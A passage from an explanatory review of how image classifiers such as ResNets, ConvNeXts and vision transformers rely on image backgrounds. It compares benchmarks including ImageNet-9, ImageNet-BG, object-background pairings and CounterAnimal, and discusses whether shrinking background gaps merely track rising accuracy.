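Random guessing would identify the hidden object in about 32 of the 31,801 images (0.1%). ResNet-18 identifies it in about 280, and the largest ResNeXt (a ResNet whose filters work in parallel groups) in about 1,870. The two ResNeXts were trained on roughly a billion extra images, so they are not ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Without them, background-only accuracy still grows fourfold between ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-b1. The extra images also don't seem to raise background use by themselves, since the smaller ResNeXt is a percentage point more accurate than EfficientNet-b1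 on unaltered images but no better on backgrounds.

For some images, the background alone was enough for every network in the table to predict the label. Sehwag and colleagues also found, for each step up in accuracy, images whose background was enough for that network and all stronger ones but not for any weaker one. This suggests that stronger networks use subtler background cues in addition to the obvious ones. However, they searched for images that fit this pattern and did not report how many images break it.

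Annotation errors may explain part of the rise. Annotators sometimes drew a box around one ant and missed the others, so an ant can remain in the "background". Sehwag and colleagues try to account for this by judging each network relative to ResNet-18, which assumes that box errors affect all networks alike. That assumption is doubtful because a stronger network is more likely to recognise the small, half-hidden ant that the annotator missed. The errors should therefore favour stronger networks. ImageNet-9 has less of this problem because its makers inspected the test images by hand. The increase there is gentler, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the inspection.

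To measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds, Sehwag and colleagues kept the object and replaced everything else with white or a texture. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy fell sharply for every network, but fell less for networks that were more accurate on the unaltered images. ResNet-18 had similar losses on noise and on plain green, yellow or grey backgrounds. On two smaller photo datasets, textures reduced accuracy more than white did. Accuracy on VOC12 fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textures, and accuracy on Caltech101 fell from 94% to 85% and 74%.

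These losses are total drops, and the test has no counterpart to Mixed-Same, so it can't separate the effect of missing context from the effect of an object looking odd on a white background. The strongest networks in the series were also trained on the billion extra images, so the extra data, as well as higher accuracy, may account for the smallest losses.

### One photograph, two networks

Both trends can hold at once because a network combines evidence from the object and the background. For example, a network might have to classify a photograph of a beetle on a leaf as either "insect" or "dog". Each part of the picture raises or lowers its score for "insect", and the network answers "insect" if the total is above zero.

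| | Weaker network | Stronger network |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the beetle | +0.6 | +4.0 |
| Contribution of the leaf | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| Contribution of a lawn, common behind dogs | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Contribution of a blank patch over the beetle | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Beetle on leaf** | +1.4, insect | +5.5, insect |
| **Leaf with the beetle covered** | −0.2, dog | +0.5, insect |
| **Beetle on lawn** | −0.2, dog | +2.5, insect |

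The stronger network can name the insect from the leaf alone because it has learned more about leaves. The lawn no longer changes its answer, since its knowledge of beetles has grown far more. Use of backgrounds rises and dependence on them falls whenever knowledge of objects grows faster than knowledge of backgrounds. The lines fitted to ImageNet-9 follow this pattern, with accuracy on Mixed-Rand rising about five times as fast as accuracy on Only-BG-T. Real networks combine object and background in their early layers, so adding their contributions separately is a simplification.

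The example also shows what accuracy leaves out. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, define reliance on a visual cue as the fall in the score of the predicted class when they remove the cue:

Δ = *z*(image) − *z*(image without the cue),

where *z* is the network's score for the class it originally predicted. They note that the cue can matter a good deal without changing the answer. If removing the leaf simply takes away its contribution, Δ is 0.8 for the weaker network and 1.5 for the stronger one. By this measure the stronger network relies more on the leaf, although only the weaker one fails on the lawn. A falling BG-Gap therefore means that backgrounds overturn fewer answers. It doesn't mean that they have less influence on the scores.

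Xiao and colleagues sorted real images in a similar way, by comparing how a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary nine-class photographs classified each photograph, its Mixed-Rand version and its background alone. In about 35% of the images, the network was right about the photograph but wrong about the Mixed-Rand version, and they conclude that it needs the background for these images. It could classify some of them from the background alone, and others only when object and background appeared together. In about 3% of the images, the original background misled the network and a random one corrected it.

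These shares agree with the accuracies, since 35 minus 3 is close to the 32.4-point gap between the network's scores on Original (86.0%) and Mixed-Rand (53.6%). Like any total drop, the 35% may include some images that the network gets wrong because of the pasting, since the same network loses 12.2 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class.

Moayeri (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, added random noise to either the object or the background. The networks were more sensitive to the object on average, but on exceptional images, even highly accurate networks lost far more from noise in the background.

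The choice of background matters too. Mixed-Rand gives each object one random background, but Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst one, and for 87.5% of the objects they found a background that made the network answer with the background's class. A single insect background could fool a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L on up to 52% of non-insect objects, although most insect backgrounds fooled it much less often. Because the search gives each object many chances to fail, the 87.5% isn't comparable with an average loss, but it does show that a network with a modest BG-Gap can still be fooled by particular backgrounds.

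### A test on 35 models

The 2020 comparisons used random, white or textured backgrounds, and none included ConvNeXt. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 pretrained models on backgrounds they graded by how closely each relates to the object. Seventeen are convolutional (ResNets, Inceptions, EfficientNets and ConvNeXts), and eighteen are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together. The transformers include the BEiT models, first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and CLIP, trained to match images with captions.

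The researchers started from ImageNet validation images with detailed object outlines. They removed the objects and filled the holes with a neural network. If traces of an object remained, a person repeated the filling or rejected the image. This gave 1,137 backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such filling in case the network restored the object. Human inspection should catch a visible object, but it might miss a fainter hint of one. The advantage of filling is that the images have no black or tiled patch to reveal the object's size.

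On these backgrounds alone, six representative models, including a ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet-B3, averaged 13.3% accuracy. The best of the 35 models reached about 40% top-five accuracy. Bersch and colleagues found the highest background-only accuracy among the BEiT and ConvNeXt models, and lower values for CLIP and for the ResNets and Inceptions, which they group as CNNs. The difference between ConvNeXt and the older convolutional networks agrees with the 2020 finding that use of backgrounds grows with accuracy. But these model families differ in training as well as accuracy, so the comparison can't show that accuracy is the cause.

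Even the wrong answers contained information about the scene. About a quarter of them were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, compared with 2.9% after the researchers shuffled the labels. Other wrong answers correctly described the visible background, such as "seashore" for a coast, but background-only accuracy counts these as mistakes.

To measure dependence, Bersch and colleagues needed a scale for how far a background is from an object. They took it from classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class, and two classes with similar lists receive high scores from similar pictures. For classes *i* and *j* with weight lists *u*, the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists:

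*D* = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*ⱼ‖).

They put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the object classes by distance from the background's own class. They pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of the backgrounds at random positions, with each object's longer side about half the picture's width or height. This produced 953,862 composites.

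Accuracy fell with distance for all 35 models. The loss between the 25 closest ranks and the 25 furthest averaged 14.5 points and ranged from 9 to 19. Both ends of the comparison contain pasted objects, so this loss resembles a BG-Gap more than a total drop, and the damage from pasting should mostly cancel. In checks of this, none of 18 measured properties, such as object size, position and outline, had a correlation with rank above 0.027. Adjusting for placement, size and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out reduced the average loss to 9.9 points, but the decline remained in every model. Adjusting for measures of the seam around the object hardly changed the result on a separate set of 30,000 composites.

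The scale is built from ten classifiers, eight of which are among the 35 tested, so the result might be circular. But the 21 models from families not used to build the scale still lost an average of 13.3 points, and accuracy declined similarly on scales derived from networks first trained without labels. The decline does depend on how relatedness is measured. With distance measured by steps in WordNet, or by how alike the photographs of two classes look, accuracy first fell and then recovered. So a background hurts accuracy more when a classifier can more easily tell its class from the object's class, but stranger scenes are not always harder.

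The decline in accuracy with distance also holds only on average over backgrounds. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance. Accuracy mostly fell with distance for natural scenes, while reversals were more common for scenes such as roads, tables and rooms. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that natural scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them. If they are right, ImageNet-9 may show larger gaps than a test with more household objects would, because seven of its nine classes are animals.

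It is harder to tell whether the more accurate of the 35 models depend less on the background, because the study doesn't sort the losses by ImageNet accuracy. Some of its figures suggest that they do. Among the vision transformers, the small ViT-S/16 lost 14.2 points, while the larger ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 lost 8.8 and 9.4, on scales that exclude each model's own weights. On a sample of the composites, the small model was right 46.3% of the time and the larger two were right 57.2% and 58.7% of the time.

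The convolutional networks don't show the same pattern. ResNet-50 lost 10.5 points, the deeper ResNet-101 lost 10.9, and EfficientNet-B3 lost 11.9. Six other ResNets and EfficientNets, which weren't used to define the scale, lost 17.2 points on average, compared with 13.3 for the 21 models from other families. Those 21 include all the ConvNeXts and BEiTs, which would fit the view that newer models depend less on backgrounds, but they also include two Inceptions from the 2010s and CLIP.

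## Does the narrowing continue in newer models?

The 2020 ImageNet-9 comparison couldn't show what happens to the gap above 80.0% ImageNet accuracy, the accuracy of its strongest ordinary network. Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover networks from 58% (AlexNet) to almost 89%. In the two tests with the widest range, the gap is still shrinking at around 84%, although in one of them it hardly changes over a long stretch in the middle. The evidence above 85% is weak because few networks were tested and nearly all of them had extra training data. The trend also isn't universal, since some of the more accurate networks lost more accuracy than a ResNet-50 did when researchers pasted small objects onto new backgrounds.

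### Ten convolutional networks on new backgrounds

The broadest comparison of ordinary convolutional networks comes from *ImageNet-BG*, by Łukasz Piekarek and Kamil Szyc. They cut objects out of photographs using the pixel-by-pixel outlines in ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet, and pasted them onto two kinds of background. The "real" backgrounds are photographs of scenes, from the SUN397 collection, and of textures such as fabric. The "abstract" ones are plain white, plain black or random noise. Human annotators then rated each class from no stars (bad) to four (very good) for how well its objects work on new backgrounds, considering their detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness.

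The table lists the ten convolutional networks in order of accuracy on the unaltered photographs. For AlexNet, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-L, this accuracy is within two points of the ImageNet accuracy in PyTorch's catalogue. Losses are in percentage points. The "best-rated" column covers only classes with four stars, and the other columns cover all classes.

| Network | Unaltered photographs | Loss on plain backgrounds | Loss on real backgrounds | Real minus plain | Loss on real backgrounds, best-rated classes |
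|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1% | 20.2 | 25.4 | 5.2 | 22.4 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 74.5% | 11.7 | 16.8 | 5.1 | 11.4 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.8% | 14.9 | 24.3 | 9.4 | 19.0 |
| VGG-19 | 76.3% | 11.2 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| RegNetY-800MF | 78.5% | 13.5 | 19.3 | 5.8 | 14.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 79.0% | 12.0 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 11.1 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 82.8% | 9.5 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
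| EfficientNetV2-M | 84.3% | 8.2 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 5.3 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

The loss on real backgrounds falls by nearly two thirds from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-L, but not steadily. VGG-19, Inception-v3, ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B3 span 6.5 points of accuracy, but their losses differ by less than 2 points. The loss then falls by 4.9 points between EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-L, whose accuracies are 2.0 points apart. Two small networks in the middle of the range, MobileNetV3 and RegNetY-800MF, lose considerably more than networks of similar accuracy.

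If the gap were levelling off, the loss would fall more slowly among the most accurate networks. A straight line fitted to all ten networks falls by 0.54 points for each extra point of accuracy, with a standard error of 0.13. Without AlexNet, which is far from the others, it falls by 0.87 points, with a standard error of 0.27, so the decline is if anything steeper at the top. The gap shrank further in the two newest networks, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-L, and they account for most of this steepness. For the other seven, with accuracies between 74% and 83%, the line falls by 0.68 points with a standard error of 0.46, which is compatible with no decline.

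The loss still stays fairly flat and then falls when only the best-rated classes are counted, going from 11.0 points for VGG-19 to 9.2 for EfficientNet-B3 and 4.9 for ConvNeXt-L. Every network loses 3 to 6 points less on these classes than on the full set, which suggests that a good part of the full-set loss comes from objects that don't cut out well. The paper's abstract gives ConvNeXt-L's decline on real backgrounds as 6.4%. This is its average loss over the classes with three or four stars, so it falls between the table's 9.5 for the full set and 4.9 for the best-rated classes.

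Piekarek and Szyc also compared three ways of choosing the real backgrounds. The choice changed a network's loss by at most 2.2 points. ConvNeXt-L had the smallest loss each time, though its lead over EfficientNetV2-M, 1.9 to 3.1 points, was fairly small compared with that variation. Extra training data probably doesn't explain the lead, because ConvNeXt-L's 84.8% is close to PyTorch's 84.4% for a version trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and versions trained on more data usually score higher.

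The comparison includes three networks that use attention, the mechanism behind transformers. On real backgrounds, MaxViT-T, which combines attention with convolution, loses 11.7 points, and SwinV2-B loses 12.9. ViT-L, a plain vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy on unaltered images, loses 18.0 points, more than VGG-19 does. So the newer designs don't all have small losses, and ConvNeXt-L loses less than any of the three.

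### Which part of the loss shrinks

Each loss in the table is the total drop from an untouched photograph to a composite, but comparing the two kinds of background allows a rough division of it. A plain background removes helpful context and leaves the damage from cutting and pasting, without suggesting another class. A real background has the same two effects and also adds a scene that may be misleading.

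Most of the improvement shows up on plain backgrounds. Between VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-L, the loss on real backgrounds falls by 6.6 points and the loss on plain ones by 5.9. The extra loss from a real scene is 5.2 points for AlexNet, 4.9 for VGG-19 and 4.2 for ConvNeXt-L, but it goes up and down in the networks between them without a clear trend. If any part of the gap has levelled off, it is probably this one. In the 2020 ImageNet-9 results, nearly two thirds of the improvement in the total drop also had little to do with misleading backgrounds.

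The division is crude, though, because random noise may confuse a network more than a white background does, and a photograph of a texture may contain no recognisable scene. Networks that got better at classifying objects on white would also do better on plain backgrounds without treating scenes any differently. On the best-rated classes, the extra loss does shrink, from 5.1 points for VGG-19 to 3.3 for ConvNeXt-L. ConvNeXt-L loses only 1.6 points on plain backgrounds there, so most of its 4.9-point loss comes from the new scenery.

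### Classes that lose and classes that gain

The average loss is 10 or 15 points, but classes differ widely. The table shows some of the classes that lose or gain the most, with accuracies averaged over all the networks tested.

| Class | Unaltered | Plain backgrounds | Real backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maypole | 98.4% | 5.4% | 10.2% |
| Neck brace | 73.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Volleyball | 93.8% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
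| Horse cart | 88.7% | 14.4% | 19.8% |
| Notebook | 16.9% | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| Tractor | 71.4% | 87.9% | 83.0% |
| Pomegranate | 65.4% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Loudspeaker | 62.2% | 81.1% | 80.1% |

The classes with the largest drops are mostly things that are usually photographed with something else. A maypole has dancers around it, a neck brace is on a neck, and a volleyball is on a court with players. Without that context, there may be little left to recognise. Annotators gave all ten of the worst classes one or two stars, so they also found the cut-outs poor. A person might not recognise a maypole reduced to a thin pole on a white background much better than a network does, so the drop on such classes is weak evidence of whether a network has learned the object.

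But some well-rated classes also lose a lot of accuracy. On a selection of the networks, accuracy for buckles fell from 83.3% to 31.5% on real backgrounds, and accuracy for leaf beetles fell from 85.2% to 52.2%. Annotators considered these objects detailed enough to be very good cut-outs, so a missing or misleading background is a more plausible cause.

Other classes gain from the move, sometimes by more than ten points. The most likely reason is that ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. A photograph labelled "notebook" may show a desk with several other objects that are also ImageNet classes, and a network that names one of them is marked wrong. Cutting out the notebook removes those other objects. Plain backgrounds help these classes more than real ones do, which fits this explanation. The average loss combines losses and gains, so it can shrink either because a network loses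 less on classes like leaf beetles or because it gains more on classes like notebooks.

More accurate models still have large background gaps on their worst classes. ResNet-152, ConvNeXt-L and MaxViT-T each lose 86.7 points on maypoles with real backgrounds, and seat belts and rugby balls are among the ten worst classes for all three. Piekarek and Szyc take this overlap as a sign that training data matter more than network design for such classes. It could also mean that the same cut-outs are unrecognisable to everyone.

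### The hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds

ImageNet-BG tests one network at a time on backgrounds that don't depend on the object. Li instead looked for the most harmful backgrounds and tested whether they do the same harm to networks that weren't used to choose them. The test uses the COCO composites described earlier, with eight kinds of object (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and eight kinds of background (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds).

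Li drew 40 classifiers from timm, a large public library of trained networks, each from a different design family. Their ImageNet accuracies run from 63.1% to 88.9%, and they include convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two. Li sorted them by accuracy, paired neighbours, and split each pair between two halves by coin flip, so that both halves had weak and strong classifiers. Li used one half, the selection half, to choose the backgrounds, and tested the other, the evaluation half.

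For each object *f* and background *b*, Li calculated a background effect

*e*(*f*, *b*) = average over the selection half of [accuracy for *f* on *b* − accuracy for *f* on plain grey].

This fills a table with eight rows and eight columns. A pairing picks one background for every object without using any background twice, so there are 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 of them. The hardest pairing, *π*\*, is the one with the lowest sum of background effects, and a computer can find it by trying them all. A classifier's drop on it is

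drop = average accuracy over 200 random pairings − accuracy on *π*\*.

MobileNetV3-Small, the weakest classifier in the evaluation half, classified 33.1% of the composites correctly in the random pairings and 23.2% in the hardest pairing, a drop of 9.9 points. All pairings use the same objects and background photographs and differ only in how they match objects to backgrounds. Because both accuracies are measured on images with pasted objects, the drop is closer to a BG-Gap than to a total drop, although it compares the worst backgrounds with random ones.

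The hardest pairing puts cars on clouds, buses on concrete walls, dogs on sky, trucks on the sea, cats on grass, airplanes on buildings, horses on snow and trains on trees. On the photographs that Li used to choose it, average accuracy in the evaluation half fell from 49.8% to 42.4%, a drop of 7.4 points. That drop is probably a little too high, because Li picked the hardest of 40,320 candidates and some of its difficulty comes from the particular photographs. Li's lower bound, which allows for the search, was only 1.3 points. Li then repeated the measurement with 1,600 new photographs and the pairing fixed in advance, and accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. The averages cover only the classifiers that passed the check for pasting damage, 18 on the first set of photographs and 14 on the second.

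The choice of halves made little difference. Li redrew the split 200 times, and the drop on the new photographs stayed between 5.8 and 7.6 points.

More accurate classifiers had smaller drops. The rank correlation between drop and ImageNet accuracy was −0.91 on the first set of photographs and −0.80 on the new one, where −1 would mean that ranking the classifiers by drop exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. Li chose this analysis after seeing the results, which risks reporting whichever pattern stands out, but the relation is strong and anyone studying background gaps would have looked for it. The second correlation isn't an independent confirmation, because it comes from nearly the same classifiers. It does show that the relation isn't due to a particular set of photographs.

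A rank correlation can't distinguish a steady decline from one that levels off, since both can give the same order. Li also lists each classifier's drop, and averaging these within accuracy ranges gives a better idea of the shape of the decline. The table covers all 20 classifiers in the evaluation half and uses the new photographs.

| ImageNet accuracy | Training images | Classifiers | Average drop |
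|---|---|---|---|
| 67.6–76.6% | ImageNet's 1,000 classes only | 7 | 9.7 points |
| 78.4–81.5% | ImageNet's 1,000 classes only | 5 | 7.1 points |
| 82.0–83.8% | ImageNet's 1,000 classes only | 3 | 3.5 points |
| 82.6% | larger collection as well | 1 | 7.7 points |
| 85.8–88.9% | larger collection as well | 4 | 4.2 points |

Among classifiers trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the drop shrinks with each higher accuracy range and shrinks fastest at the top, as does the loss on ImageNet-BG. The next four classifiers are more accurate, but their drop is no smaller. This could be the start of a levelling off, or it could be chance, because the groups are small and the 90% interval for a single classifier extends about 3.5 points either way. Also, none of the three classifiers between 82.0% and 83.8% accuracy is an ordinary convolutional network. One is a transformer, one mixes convolution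 with attention, and the third, FocalNet, uses a substitute for attention.

As a group, the five classifiers with larger training collections had smaller drops than the other fifteen on every set of photographs. Measured against the average over all 64 combinations, their drops were 3.3, 4.6 and 3.5 points on three successive sets, compared with 8.0, 7.2 and 7.7 for the others. This doesn't show that the extra images were responsible, because four of the five are also the most accurate classifiers in the half. The fifth, ReXNet-R, had a drop of 7.7 points on the new photographs despite its extra data.

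### Two combinations behind most of the drop

Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for about 70% of the drop on the new photographs. Accuracy for airplanes was 22.9 points lower on buildings than on random backgrounds, and accuracy for trucks was 13.9 points lower on the sea. Accuracy for cars was slightly higher on clouds than on random backgrounds, and accuracy for dogs was only about a point lower on sky.

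When Li removed the airplanes, trucks, buildings and sea, the hardest pairing of the remaining six objects lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on the new photographs, with a lower bound of 0.6. Li had decided in advance to count a drop as transferring to new classifiers and photographs only if its lower bound was above 3 points, so this drop doesn't count. So a difference of a few points between two classifiers' drops may mostly reflect how they treat airplanes.

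The airplane result may be partly due to how the test scores answers. Li adds up the probabilities of each object's ImageNet classes, which can favour objects with many classes, as with the dogs in ImageNet-9. Here "dog" covers 118 classes and "airplane" only one. Consistent with this, backgrounds had almost no effect on dogs. But horses and trains also have only one class each, and neither lost much, so this can't be the whole explanation.

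Rarity doesn't explain it either, because a background can greatly reduce accuracy without being unusual for the object. In COCO, 37% of the photographs that contain an airplane also contain a building, while only 2% of those with a truck contain the sea. However, only one of the 40 classifiers trained on COCO, according to their documentation, and ImageNet's photographs of airplanes may show fewer buildings.

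### ImageNet-9 with newer networks

The most direct way to continue the 2020 study would be to run newer networks on ImageNet-9 and plot their BG-Gaps against ImageNet accuracy. A later study ran 24 ready-made ImageNet classifiers on the test set, including ResNets, Wide-ResNets, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts and several transformers. It aimed to interpret how a classifier responds to a changed image, so it describes the networks together instead of listing each one's gap beside its accuracy. Its results don't settle whether the BG-Gap has levelled off, but they are relevant to how to measure it.

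A network counts as relying on an image's background if it classifies the Mixed-Same version correctly and the Mixed-Rand version either changes its answer or lowers the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20. This definition catches some of the background's influence on a network's scores that the BG-Gap misses.

The study also suggests that a ranking of networks by how much they react to backgrounds can depend on how the reaction is measured. The study started each pair of images from a shared blurred picture and revealed them gradually, either by sharpening the whole picture or by filling it in patch by patch. At each stage, the response was the difference between the probabilities that the network gave to the correct class in the two images. The study then ranked the networks by the average size of this response. The rankings from the two methods had a rank correlation of only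 0.17, although both methods ended with the same images. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the study counted only the responses that pointed in the same direction as the final difference. The BG-Gap avoids this problem because it uses only the finished images.

### Small objects and objects in corners

ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-BG mostly show objects as photographers framed them, large and near the middle. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested what happens when objects are small or off-centre. They cut out the rectangle around each object in ImageNet's validation photographs and used a neural network to fill the hole. They then pasted the object back at 56, 84 or 112 pixels square in a 224-by-224 image, either in the centre or in the top right corner. They used either the object's own filled-in background or one from a random photograph.

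The table shows how much accuracy each network lost when an object in the centre was moved from its own background to a random one. Both versions contain a pasted rectangle, so the difference excludes most of the accuracy lost to pasting itself. The rectangle also includes some of the original background, which probably makes the losses smaller than if the object had been carefully cut out along its outline.

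| Network | ImageNet accuracy | 56 pixels | 84 pixels | 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain training | 76.1% | 29.9 points | 28.0 points | 19.3 points |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 80.2% | 34.0 points | 38.8 points | 16.6 points |
| ResNet-50, heavily altered training images | 80.3% | 36.0 points | 32.4 points | 27.8 points |
| CoAtNet | 83.6% | 35.5 points | 40.7 points | 27.3 points |
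| MViTv2 | 83.8% | 36.0 points | 37.9 points | 22.5 points |
| Hiera | 84.5% | 44.8 points | 45.8 points | 26.8 points |
| ConvNeXt-Base, extra data | 85.9% | 39.5 points | 23.6 points | 12.4 points |

These losses are much larger than the BG-Gaps on ImageNet-9. Even the largest pasted object covers only a quarter of the image, while Fatima and colleagues estimate that objects in ImageNet fill about half of it on average, so the background takes up more of the image than usual. The loss also doesn't shrink steadily as accuracy rises. At 112 pixels, the pretrained ResNet-50 loses 16.6 points, while CoAtNet, which mixes convolution with attention, and the transformers MViTv2 and Hiera lose between 22 and 28, though all three are more accurate on ImageNet. ConvNeXt-Base does best at 112 and 84 pixels, but it was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, so its advantage may come from the extra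 images.

Gaps are hard to compare at the smallest object size because several networks score near the bottom of the scale. With a 56-pixel object on a random background, the pretrained ResNet-50 is right 11.8% of the time and ConvNeXt-Base 20.2%. ConvNeXt-Base still has the larger loss, 39.5 points against 34.0, because it is much better on the object's own background (59.6% against 45.8%). A small gap at this size can be a sign that a network recognises few small objects on any background and so has little accuracy to lose.

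In the first and third rows, Fatima and colleagues compare a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs with one trained by a newer method, which erases parts of the training images, distorts them and blends them together. The newer method raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.2 points but increased the background loss at every size. For a 112-pixel object in the corner, the loss grew from 17.6 to 31.8 points, and accuracy on a random background fell from 46.6% to 36.4%. So a gain in ImageNet accuracy can come with a larger background gap, at least for objects smaller or further from the centre than the network is used to.

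The object's position affected accuracy less than its size did. On random backgrounds, moving a 112-pixel object from the centre to the corner lowered ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 6.5 points, while shrinking the object from 112 to 56 pixels in the centre lowered it by 47.3. Both effects probably come from the training photographs, which rarely show the object in a corner.

Fatima and colleagues also built a harder version from backgrounds that are unusually informative about their own classes, such as those of gondolas, bobsleds and volleyballs. They combined these with objects that networks normally recognise well without the background, mostly dog breeds. For 112-pixel objects in the centre, ConvNeXt-Base fell from 83.2% on the objects' own backgrounds to 45.4% on the substituted ones, and the pretrained ResNet-50 fell from 79.4% to 35.6%. Hiera fell to 16.0%. This version has only ten classes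 of object, and seemingly few images per class, so small differences between networks mean little. But an informative background can clearly still make a network with more than 84% ImageNet accuracy misclassify a recognisable dog.

Training can reduce the loss at these sizes without a change to the network's design. After Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on composites with equal numbers of every size, position and kind of background, accuracy on a random background fell by 1.9 points for a 112-pixel object in the centre and by 7.7 for a 56-pixel one. Some of the improvement comes from the network adapting to pasted objects, as with the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds.

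### Photographs without any pasting

All these tests use edited images, which newer networks may simply handle better. Unedited photographs of objects in unusual places avoid this problem. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents CounterAnimal, a collection of such photographs. It covers 45 kinds of animal that match ImageNet classes, with one group of photographs of each animal on a common background and another on a plausible but unusual one. The measure is the drop in accuracy from the common group to the unusual one.

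The study focused on CLIP, whose accuracy fell markedly on the unusual backgrounds. Supervised ImageNet classifiers were less affected. Wang and colleagues write that the background cues in CounterAnimal have "limited influence for ImageNet models". Taken alone, this would suggest that ordinary classifiers have largely overcome the problem on real photographs.

The test's design is evidence against that reading. According to the project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, earlier test sets were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers and might not reveal those of CLIP, so the team collected one that would. A background that misleads CLIP may not mislead a ResNet, which learned from different photographs. The small drop in ImageNet classifiers' accuracy on CounterAnimal therefore shows that they don't share all of CLIP's background cues, but it doesn't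 measure how much they rely on their own.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of the gaps reported for CLIP on CounterAnimal. The test's two groups contain photographs of different animals, so an animal in an unusual place may also be smaller, further away or partly hidden. Composites avoid this problem because the same object appears on both backgrounds. CounterAnimal is still used, though sometimes for other purposes. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering a model by changing its internal representation of an image, uses the common group for training and validation.

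Results on another set of unedited photographs are less reassuring. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues identified features that ImageNet classifiers associate with a class although they aren't part of the object. They then collected real photographs showing these features and measured how strongly classifiers still predicted the class. The features heavily influenced every classifier trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Classifiers first trained on the full ImageNet, with around 21,000 classes, were influenced less but were far from immune, and models trained on even larger collections did no better than classifiers first trained on the full ImageNet.

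This test measures how much a classifier uses the cues, not how much it depends on them, so a ConvNeXt could score badly and still lose little accuracy when an object moves. The test does show that classifiers from 2022 still made strong use of the cues, even as the losses on composites shrank.

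## Does the gap only track overall accuracy?

The gap is still shrinking in the most accurate ordinary networks, but this may have little to do with backgrounds. A network near 100% accuracy gets most images right by a wide margin, so a disturbance of a given strength changes fewer of its answers than it would in a network whose decisions are often close. A more accurate network can therefore lose fewer points even if a strange background disturbs it just as much. If so, the narrowing is only a by-product of rising accuracy, and newer networks handle backgrounds no differently from older ones.

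The gap can clearly shrink as accuracy nears 100%, even if changing the background disturbs the network just as much. To tell whether this explains the observed trend, we need to define "just as much" and then estimate how much the gap would shrink from the limit alone. This is a separate question from whether a network's accuracy is enough to predict its gap. The gap could be predictable from accuracy and still shrink faster than the 100% limit requires, if more accurate networks also rely less on backgrounds. Or the limit could explain the average trend while networks of equal accuracy have very different gaps.

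### What "no change" would look like

Let *a* be a network's accuracy before the background changes. For the BG-Gap this is accuracy on Mixed-Same, and for the total drop it is accuracy on the untouched photographs. There are three simple ways to state the hypothesis that networks have not changed.

Under a constant point loss, every network loses the same number of percentage points. Under a constant proportional loss, every network loses the same share of the answers it used to get right. Under a constant log-odds shift, every network loses the same amount on a scale that stretches out near 0% and 100%. The log-odds of an accuracy are

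*x* = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)),

which is 0 at 50%, 1.73 at 85% and 2.94 at 95%. The logistic function *s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) converts log-odds back to accuracy. If a new background lowers the log-odds by *d*, then

gap = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *d*).

A network with 70% accuracy has log-odds of 0.847. With *d* = 0.5, the new background lowers them to 0.347, or 58.6% accuracy, so the gap is 11.4 points. A related scale is the network's error rate after the change divided by its error rate before. The table shows the gap each baseline predicts at higher accuracies if all of them start from an 11.4-point gap at 70%.

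| What stays constant | Gap at 70% | Gap at 85% | Gap at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost (11.4) | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Share of right answers lost (16.3%) | 11.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| Log-odds shift (0.5) | 11.4 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Ratio of error rates (1.38) | 11.4 | 5.7 | 1.9 |

Under the first two baselines, any narrowing of the gap counts as an improvement. The sceptical argument therefore depends on the third or fourth, under which a gap can shrink by three quarters while nothing else changes.

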